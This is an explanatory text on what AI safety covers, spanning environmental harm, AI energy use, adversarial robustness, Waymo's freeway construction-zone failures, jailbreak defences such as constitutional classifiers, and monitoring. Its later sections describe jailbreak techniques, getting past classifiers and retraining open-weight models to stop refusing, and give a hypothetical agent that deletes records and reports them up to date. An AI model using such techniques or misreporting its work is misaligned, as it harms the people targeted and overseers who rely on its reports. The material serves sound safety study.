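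The American institute had said its purpose was to help "advance the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

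CAISI's new tasks nevertheless include a good deal of security work. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told it to look for backdoors in rival countries' systems, serve as industry's main point of contact with the government, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

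MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both are partly right. Testing for weapons-related abilities continued, but the body that does it now also has to promote the industry it tests. The word "demonstrable" also gives priority to dangers that tests can already reveal over those, such as loss of control, that may not appear until later.

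Neither institute's new priorities include much about problems like a hospital chatbot giving wrong doses. Such harm is unintended, and it is neither a crime nor a threat to national security.

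## Whether harm to the environment counts

The broad definition covers harm to the environment as well as to people. By this definition, an AI system that poisons a river has done harm even if nobody drinks the water. Few short definitions of AI safety mention the environment. Mentions of it appear mainly in engineering standards and in the laws and official guidance that resemble them.

### An inheritance from engineering

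According to Habli, safety engineers have traditionally been concerned first with physical health and then with property, and have more recently added psychological wellbeing and the environment. Fearnley and Habli write that environmental damage has gained recognition particularly in high-impact industries such as transport and energy.

The revised definition of harm in IEC 61508 reflects this change. Under the 1998 wording, a factory that killed every fish in a river would have done no harm in the standard's sense if nobody fell ill.

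Fearnley and Habli treat the environment as part of the traditional meaning of safety. Someone who wants to return to that meaning and exclude biased hiring from AI safety would still have to include environmental harm, such as a poisoned river.

### Three kinds of environmental harm

Suppose an AI system controls the waste tanks at a chemical plant and is supposed to hold back contaminated water until the solvent level falls below a limit. One night a sensor sticks at a low reading, so the system opens the valve and poisons the river. This is inadvertent harm. It could also happen with a working sensor if the operators reward the system for low readings, because the system may learn to open the valve while the sensor is off for cleaning.

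At another plant, a manager asks a chatbot how to release solvent without inspectors tracing it, and follows its plan. He may only want to save money, but this is deliberate misuse because he knows the release is harmful.

The third kind of harm comes from building and running AI. Slattery and colleagues write that powerful processors run for days or weeks to train a model, that data centres need water for cooling, and that chips contain metals such as cobalt and nickel, whose extraction damages the environment.

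This third kind of harm is hard to classify as inadvertent or deliberate. The operator of a data centre doesn't want the emissions but knows about them. If knowing about emissions were enough to make using AI misuse, almost anyone who asked a chatbot for a recipe and knew that power stations burn gas would be misusing it. Harm from resource use is closer to the harms of widespread adoption, such as nurses losing the habit of checking doses.

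### What the official definitions cover

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes environmental harm in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to the environment or property, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

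The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a similar definition of an "AI incident" the same year. It includes harm to the environment, even when the harm isn't serious, and harm to communities. It covers events and circumstances in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" leads to harm. NIST, the US standards institute, also covers the environment in its definition of a safe system, but only under defined conditions.

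The OECD's and NIST's definitions cover the spill, and the EU's does too if the spill is bad enough. It is less clear whether they all cover the manager's dumping. The OECD's definition does because he used an AI system to do the damage. Someone would have to argue that a chatbot answering a question is an "incident" for the EU's to cover it. Whether NIST's covers it depends on whether the defined conditions include users like him.

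Electricity use is the environmental harm that least fits the definition of AI safety. A data centre drawing its normal power has not had an incident, and one system's share of the world's emissions hardly endangers the environment. The OECD's wording is loose enough to include the emissions from training a model, though an incident register that listed every training run would be useless. The EU and NIST deal with resource use separately. As adopted, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. In its risk framework, NIST asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training, but under a different heading from safety.

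Slattery and colleagues' classification of AI risks, by contrast, gives energy, materials and carbon footprints as examples of "environmental harm". That category is in a different part of the classification from "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The chemical spill would fit better among the system failures, and the dumping under misuse. If an official asked a lawyer and a user of this classification to list AI's environmental harms, the two lists could have nothing in common.

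| Definition or category | Spill by the AI controller | Dumping with a chatbot's help | Energy, water and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious incident | Yes, if serious | Arguable | No |
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| NIST, safe AI | Yes | Depends on the defined conditions | Probably not |
| Slattery and colleagues, environmental harm | Fits better under system failures | Fits better under misuse | Yes |
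| Harding and Kirk-Giannini, AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers all three because it counts harm from developing AI as well as from using it.

### How much electricity AI uses

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that data centres' consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today.

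These totals are not for AI alone, since data centres also stream films and store bank records. But the IEA's growth rates allow a rough upper limit. A rise of 17% to 485 TWh means that data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Centres focused on AI used 50% more, so a third of their 2025 consumption, $A$, was new. If the other centres didn't cut their use, that third can't be more than the whole increase:

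$$\frac{A}{3} \le 70 \text{ TWh} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \le 210 \text{ TWh}.$$

AI-focused centres therefore used at most about 43% of data centres' electricity, or roughly 0.65% of the world's. This limit is only approximate for AI as a whole, because some models run in ordinary data centres or on phones.

The starting figures are uncertain too. The IEA combines company reports with other evidence, including satellite tracking of new data centres, but companies disclose their energy use unevenly. For Amazon's cloud business, the IEA had to infer electricity use from figures on water. There are also no comprehensive statistics on how often people use AI, or for what.

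The IEA says future energy demand depends on how efficient AI becomes, how many people use it and what they ask it to do. Energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search were a simple AI text query instead, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Generating a video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

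Greater efficiency has not reduced the total electricity used by AI-focused data centres. If the energy needed for a given task fell tenfold in a year when their electricity use rose by 50%, they did the equivalent of about 15 times as much work. This estimate is rough because it treats training as if it were more tasks.

Data centres' carbon emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity. The IEA projects that these emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

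AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than its own consumption. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It is not yet clear whether AI will increase or reduce energy use overall.

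### Whether energy use is a safety problem

Some researchers routinely list resource use among AI's harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 classification by Weidinger and colleagues that lists the energy used to train and run models alongside hate speech, misinformation and loss of privacy. They suggest that a safety evaluation could include environmental harm done while training a model, and they complain that a focus on catastrophe marginalizes such harm.

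The Ada Lovelace Institute's expansive list of harms, which Fearnley and Habli describe, gives another reason to include resource use. The list includes poor labour practices as "upstream" harms, which arise before a system reaches its users. If the treatment of workers who label training data is a safety matter, then smoke from the power station that supplied the training run seems to be one too.

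The opposing view is that AI's harm to the environment is a matter for ordinary environmental policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks, and the same measures reduce emissions from both. The IEA concludes that energy policies and technologies affect energy demand far more than any economic growth from AI does. For data centres, it recommends better planning of power stations and grid connections, fair charges for grid upgrades, and incentives for operators to use less power when the grid is under strain, none of which requires knowledge of how neural networks work.

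AI developers can save some electricity by sending easy questions to a small model and only hard ones to a large model. They can also publish their energy use, which the IEA now has to estimate. But they already have a reason to save electricity, because they pay for it.

Car regulators test crash protection and exhaust separately, and few people would call a car unsafe because it burns a lot of petrol. But the two are connected, since a heavier frame may protect passengers better and make the car burn more fuel. AI has similar trade-offs. If the hospital had a second model of the same size check every answer from its medicines chatbot, it might catch more wrong doses while nearly doubling the electricity used per answer. Someone has to weigh the added safety against the extra electricity, which is easier if the safety team knows how much energy the check uses.

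Taken literally, "harm to the environment" includes AI's emissions, and anyone deciding whether to build a large model should count them. But they are a poor test of whether a particular system is safe. Engineers can set an acceptable rate of spills for a system that controls an industrial plant, but an acceptable level of emissions depends on what every other electricity user is doing. It makes more sense to leave the remedies mostly to energy policy.

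### For people's sake or its own, and animals

The EU, OECD and NIST definitions list the environment beside human health and property, so poisoning a river counts as harm even if no person is hurt. The definitions don't include a reason for protecting the environment, so a reader who values rivers only for fishing and drinking water can accept the wording as easily as one who thinks a river matters in its own right.

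None of the three definitions mentions animals. Wild animals count as part of the environment, at least when the damage affects a population or its habitat. Farm animals count mainly as property. If an AI system that ventilates a barn fails and a thousand pigs suffocate, every one of these definitions could cover the farmer's loss. If the system works perfectly and helps the farmer crowd in twice as many pigs, the animals may suffer far more, but neither the farmer's property nor his health is harmed.

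Slattery and colleagues' classification has 24 subdomains, and none is specifically about animals either. One covers the welfare and rights of AI systems, although only 3% of the frameworks they reviewed discuss that subject.

### What technical researchers do about it

Few technical AI safety methods are specifically about the environment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini survey ways of preventing harm from current systems, including filtering training data, supervising models that know more than their supervisors, screening inputs and outputs, and marking AI-generated text. None is aimed specifically at environmental damage, even though their definition covers it. Fearnley and Habli find that safety cases concentrate on physical harm, which they attribute to standards in industries such as cars and defence that have traditionally focused on people's health and property. Both surveys are broad,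 and neither includes a count of papers on the environment.

The shortage matters less for spills and dumping than for energy use. A method that helps a controller cope with a stuck sensor works the same way whether people or only fish live downstream. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for poisons could be extended to requests for help with illegal dumping. The catastrophes that leading developers' safety rules are meant to prevent could devastate the environment as well as kill people.

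Testers have to consider environmental harm before they choose what to test. A team that considered only harm to people might test a chemical plant's controller on every leak that could reach the workers, but never check how it operates the outflow valve to the river when a sensor sticks.

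## Robustness: behaving as intended under unfamiliar conditions and attack

The chemical plant's sensor might stick by accident, or because someone jammed it to poison the river. A robust controller would keep behaving as intended in either case. Researchers treat unfamiliar conditions and attacks as different mathematical problems, and a system can handle one very well and the other badly.

### Unfamiliar data

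Developers usually train a model to make its average error small on the kind of data they have. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this goal in a form equivalent to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a patient's symptoms and pulse, and $y$ is the right answer, such as whether the patient is having a heart attack. Each pair comes from the distribution $D$, which describes what cases turn up and how often. The model's weights are $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases drawn from $D$. Training adjusts the weights to make this average as small as possible.

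In use, the cases come from some other distribution, $Q$. What matters to patients is the average loss of the same weights on the new cases:

$$R_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Distribution shift is the difference between $D$ and $Q$. The developer wants $R_Q(\theta)$ to be small but has to choose $\theta$ before seeing much of $Q$.

Suppose the hospital's triage tool misses 5% of heart attacks in men and 20% in women. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of heart attack patients are men, so the tool misses 8% overall. At a second hospital, half of heart attack patients are women, and the same tool misses 12.5%. An engineer who knew that half were women could have predicted that figure from the first hospital's records.

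Other shifts are harder to foresee. If doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the pulse, a normal pulse may no longer be reassuring, and engineers can't tell how misleading it has become from records made before the change. They can collect more varied data or have the system pass unusual inputs to a person, which is a form of monitoring.

### An adversary who chooses the input

An average over $Q$ is little use against an attacker, because he studies the model and then picks the input that suits him. Mądry and colleagues therefore change the goal of training. They define a set $S$ of changes that the attacker may make to an input, and look for weights that hold up against the worst of them:

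$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The new symbol $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds to the input. For a photograph, $S$ might contain every way of making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging change in $S$, and the outer minimum is over the weights, as before. The right answer $y$ stays the same because the changes should be too slight to turn a picture of a cat into anything else.

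Adversarial training is one way to approximate this goal. The developer takes a training example, holds the weights fixed and searches for a small change that makes the model's answer worse. They then adjust the weights so that the model answers the altered example correctly, and repeat the process with new examples. They have to search afresh after each adjustment because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

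### A linear example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a very simple kind of model to explain how tiny changes to an input can do so much damage. A hypothetical program might look for heart attacks in a heart tracing of 1,000 readings. It multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and sounds an alarm if the total is above zero. One patient's tracing scores 0.5, so the alarm sounds.

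An attacker can change each reading by 0.1. He lowers every reading that has a positive weight and raises every reading that has a negative one, so that all 1,000 changes push the score down. Together they move it by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.0.$$

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the alarm stays silent.

Now suppose that electrical interference changes each reading by the same amount, but up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of the total, measured by its standard deviation, is

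$$\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.03.$$

To reduce the score to zero, the interference would have to push at least 750 of the 1,000 readings in the harmful direction. That is as likely as getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{54}$.

The hospital could therefore test the program on a billion such tracings with interference and never see it miss this patient. Its average accuracy would look perfect, yet the attacker could silence the alarm for anyone who scores below 1.0. A bigger test like this wouldn't reveal the problem, because interference almost never produces the attacker's pattern.

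The gap widens as inputs get larger, because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 readings, the attacker's effect is about 32 times that of typical random changes. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is nearly 390.

The attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each number in the input. For a neural network, the attacker can calculate this from the gradient, which shows how changing each number would affect the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues change every number by one small step in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each, which makes a stronger attack.

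Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear program. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against this, reporting that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions these attacks use. The example is still a sound warning about averages, but it doesn't fully explain why image-recognition networks fail.

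### What adversarial training gains and costs

Goodfellow and colleagues tried their attack on a type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. It misread 89.4% of the digits altered by the attack. After training on randomly changed digits, it still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked ones, roughly as one would expect from the linear example. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9% and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

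Photographs have proved much harder. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries, and let the attacker shift each colour value by about 3% of its range. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of the attacked pictures correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the current record as 75.28%.

The robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training.

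Part of that difference may come from the design of the two networks, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Among CIFAR-10 models built to resist this kind of attack, accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Of the 186 robust models he covered across three image datasets, only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Most papers report a robust model's accuracy on ordinary images but not what an ordinary model would have scored.

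The protection also covers only the changes included in $S$. A network that withstands slight colour changes may still fail if the attacker rotates the picture, as the pirate does in the copyright example from Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues.

### Waymo's cars and closed lanes

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a good average safety record but a recurring problem with one unusual situation, construction zones. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides as part of a recall over how its cars detect them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year.

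On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all cities, including those outside California, but continued rides on ordinary streets. It said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

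Construction zones are a clear case of distribution shift. Cones and temporary signs take precedence over the lane markings that a car can normally follow, and the layout differs from one site to the next. This may be why, as the DMV found, Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped the "recurrent incursions".

Waymo's defence rests on averages. In September it compared its cars with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles. The cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%. If 841 is 82% of the crashes expected of human drivers, that expected number, $N$, is

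$$N = \frac{841}{0.82} \approx 1{,}026,$$

which leaves about 185 crashes that involved Waymo's cars.

The 1,026 crashes are an estimate of how many human drivers would have had, while the 185 are crashes that happened. The estimate depends on which roads and drivers are used for comparison and on the allowance made for unreported minor crashes. Loupia warns that the result needs qualifying because of the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

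Hughes was responding to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo and also found a large benefit. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. If Waymo did a larger share of its driving in places like San Francisco, its overall figure would get worse even if the cars stayed the same, as the triage tool's did at the second hospital.

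We can learn little about closed lanes from either comparison. If 15 of the cars' drives into work zones had each ended in an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen from 185 to 200, and its reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80.5%. Few people would notice that change, though 15 crashes among road workers on foot would be serious.

The DMV can be right to keep Waymo's cars off freeways for now even if, as Waymo says, they hurt fewer people than human drivers do. The DMV's order is a form of capability control because it limits where the cars may operate. Before lifting it, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It would also help to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes, because a comparison with people should cover rare situations as well as the average mile.

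### Screening what goes into and comes out of a language model

The man who asks the medicines chatbot how to poison a relative can attack it with words. The set $S$ is much harder to define for him than for someone altering a photograph, because he can rephrase his request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. This kind would most help a novice make a weapon, because he would need reliable answers at many successive steps.

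*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One additional model, the input classifier, screens what the user types, and another, the output classifier, screens the answer as Claude writes it. After each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold.

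To train the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers first write a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and the kinds to block, such as explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests then produces questions and answers of each kind. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak styles. They also have a model generate new attacks, and they add many harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything technical. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

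As in adversarial training, the developers look for attacks and train the model on them. But nobody can calculate the worst possible prompt the way one can calculate a damaging change to the heart tracing, so people and models have to guess at it.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. They invited 405 people to attack one, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a fault in the surrounding software had let the answer continue after the classifier flagged it.

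The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The researchers therefore built a more lenient version to block information on chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques they had left out of its training. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

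These results are impressive, but people could not comfortably use the version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack. The 5% for the lenient version, which they could use, is an average over 5,681 attempts that the researchers fixed in advance, so it doesn't show what a determined person could do against that version.

### Cheaper classifiers and new attacks

Further testing soon found weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that examines the answer together with the question.

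That made the system need more computation, so they added a first check that requires little. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The final version estimates whether the conversation is harmful from a weighted sum of these activations, much like the weighted sum of readings in the linear example. It sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5%, to a full classifier.

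| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Check on activations first, classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

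The final system clearly costs less than the first, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it were no better, we would expect 198,000 attempts to reveal 3.7 high-risk weaknesses. Assuming the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems were also tested on different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

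A reward programme may also fail to attract the best attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one after substantial effort, using automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most people, but it amounts to 500 refusals in every million conversations. If ten of those million conversations came from people who wanted a weapon, at least 490 of the refusals would affect somebody else. Students and chemists probably receive most of these mistaken refusals, because Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

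### What attackers could still do in 2026

Defences now vary greatly between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the research organisation FAR.AI ran in June and July. The researchers gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in one of five areas covering various weapons and hacking.

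| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues think the stronger results reflect more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They also point out that a terrorist who can't get help from one model can try another. Anthropic's careful screening does little to protect a relative someone wants to poison if the poisoner can get the same answer from Grok.

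A score of zero doesn't mean that a model is secure. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations worked, there would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. This is only a rough estimate, because the actual sample was split equally among the basic strategies, but the problem is the same as in testing the heart program with random interference.

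FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which a program tries a prompt, observes the result and improves the next attempt. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, though they cost more. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and the strongest evaded the classifiers almost every time. Fable 5's perfect score against fixed attacks is not evidence that it resists adaptive ones better than those models, although it is newer and may do so.

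The results of Zhu and colleagues also mean that developers can no longer assume an attacker who gets past the safeguards will receive a poor answer. Jailbreaks used to make models less competent, because a model that has to decode a strange request or disguise its answer has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test drop from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose much less. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 model lost 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The strongest jailbreak caused almost no loss.

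### Models that anyone can download

All the models FAR.AI tested run on their developers' computers, so a company can fix a weakness the day after someone finds it. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, and a later fix won't reach their copy unless they install the update.

An attacker who has the model's weights also has better information than one using a hosted service. On a hosted service, the attacker sees only what the system returns, so he has to learn from refusals and partial answers. With the weights, he can calculate the gradient to find which changes to his prompt would help. He can write the beginning of the model's answer himself, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. He can also make as many attempts as his computer allows, without anyone noticing.

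An open-weight model could help someone attack a closed one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altered images of digits that fooled one network often fooled another. Images designed against an ordinary network misled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and images designed against the adversarially trained network misled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Attacks on language models don't always transfer, and companies patch the ones that become well known, but an attacker can still practise on an open model in private before trying the hosted one.

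Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but a malicious user can retrain it to comply. This makes it more important to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, which falls under capability control.

### Whether one method works against both kinds of harm

Adversarial training improved performance on both ordinary and altered digits, though only slightly on ordinary ones, and it nearly always worsened performance on ordinary photographs. That would usually be a bad tradeoff for the hospital's triage tool, because few people have a reason to forge a heart tracing, while patients with real heart attacks arrive every week. A company that uses face recognition to control entry to a laboratory might accept the tradeoff, because it expects people to try to fool the camera.

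Output classifiers more plausibly serve both purposes, since they assess what the model has written and don't need to establish why the user asked. But they would not protect a patient if the model told the nurse a dose that was ten times too high, because a wrong dose looks like any other dose. The hospital would need to check it against a reliable drug handbook.

A classifier can also cause inadvertent harm. If the hospital makes it strict enough to stop the poisoner, it may delay a nurse who asks the same question while treating an overdose. Verified staff accounts would ease this conflict, but they wouldn't make the classifier better at telling the two requests apart.

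In the same way, Waymo's engineers can learn a lot about careless motorists from millions of miles of ordinary driving, but little about someone who moves the cones to send a car into a work zone. They could train and test the cars on deliberately misplaced cones, which might also prepare the cars for sites where workers have set the cones out badly. This would help most if malicious and careless layouts were similar, but they may not be, because a malicious person can look for the arrangement that the cars handle worst.

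## Monitoring: detecting harm and its warning signs

The hospital can't make its medicines chatbot robust enough to never give a wrong dose or help a poisoner, so it also needs to detect when either happens. It could monitor users' messages, the chatbot's replies, the model's internal activations, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and how people use the service over time.

### What there is to watch

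A monitor that reads inputs can raise an alarm before the model answers. For example, it can flag a request for an undetectable poison, because the request itself is a warning sign. But it would have had nothing to flag when the nurse asked an ordinary question and the model answered with a dose ten times too high.

Outputs are closer to the harm. A simple program could compare every dose in the chatbot's answers with a drug handbook. It would catch the wrong figure the chatbot gave the nurse, but it would not flag an accurate answer about how much of a drug is fatal. If the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as running programs or changing files, those actions are outputs too. If an agent deleted half of a set of records and then reported "The records are up to date", a monitor that read only that message would miss the deletion.

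A monitor can also read a model's activations, the internal numbers that Cunningham and colleagues used for their first check on Claude. To build such a detector, researchers run the model on conversations they have already labelled harmful or harmless, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two. A detector trained on questions about weapons can't be expected to respond to a wrong dose. It also produces a number without an explanation, and a hospital that uses someone else's model over the internet usually can't see the activations.

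Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. A pharmacist who read it might find that the chatbot had no figure for the rare drug and had used one from a similar drug, although the answer showed no doubt. The chain of thought leaves out anything the model computes without writing it down.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. One question about a fatal dose could come from a frightened parent. An innocent explanation is harder to find when one person opens twenty accounts on the same afternoon and uses each to ask about a different step in making a poison. The signals are counts, times and links between accounts, such as a shared payment card. They don't help against a poisoner who needs only one answer, and a company can find them only by keeping records of everyone's use.

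### A score and a threshold

Whatever signal a monitor uses, someone has to turn it into a decision. Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases, usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's confidence in its own answer as a very simple detection score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", which means detecting inputs unlike the training data.

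Suppose the hospital's triage tool puts each patient $x$ into one of three categories: urgent, soon or can wait. The network first computes a raw number $f_k(x)$ for each category $k$. A formula called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

For a familiar kind of patient, the raw numbers might be 4, 1 and 0, which give a score of 94%. For a patient with a condition missing from the training data, they might be 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which give 51%. If the hospital sets the threshold at 70%, the tool handles the first patient normally and sends the second to a doctor.

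To choose a threshold, the hospital could try several on 1,000 ordinary patients and 100 unusual ones. The results might look like this:

| Alarm if confidence is at or below | Unusual patients flagged (true alarm rate) | Ordinary patients flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| 80% | 75 of 100 (75%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| 90% | 90 of 100 (90%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

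A higher threshold catches more unusual patients and wastes more of the doctor's time. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the false alarms take 40 minutes at the lowest threshold and ten hours at the highest. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many doctors are available.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the confidence figure is misleading on its own, because networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers. Their method only requires that misclassified or unfamiliar cases tend to score lower than the rest. *Igeood* (2022), which proposes a different detector, describes the probabilities as "spiky", meaning too concentrated on one answer. If training had made all of the triage tool's raw numbers three times larger, the unusual patient's score would rise from 51% to 79% and pass the 70% threshold, though the tool would have no more information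 about his condition. The hospital therefore has to set the threshold by testing it on real cases.

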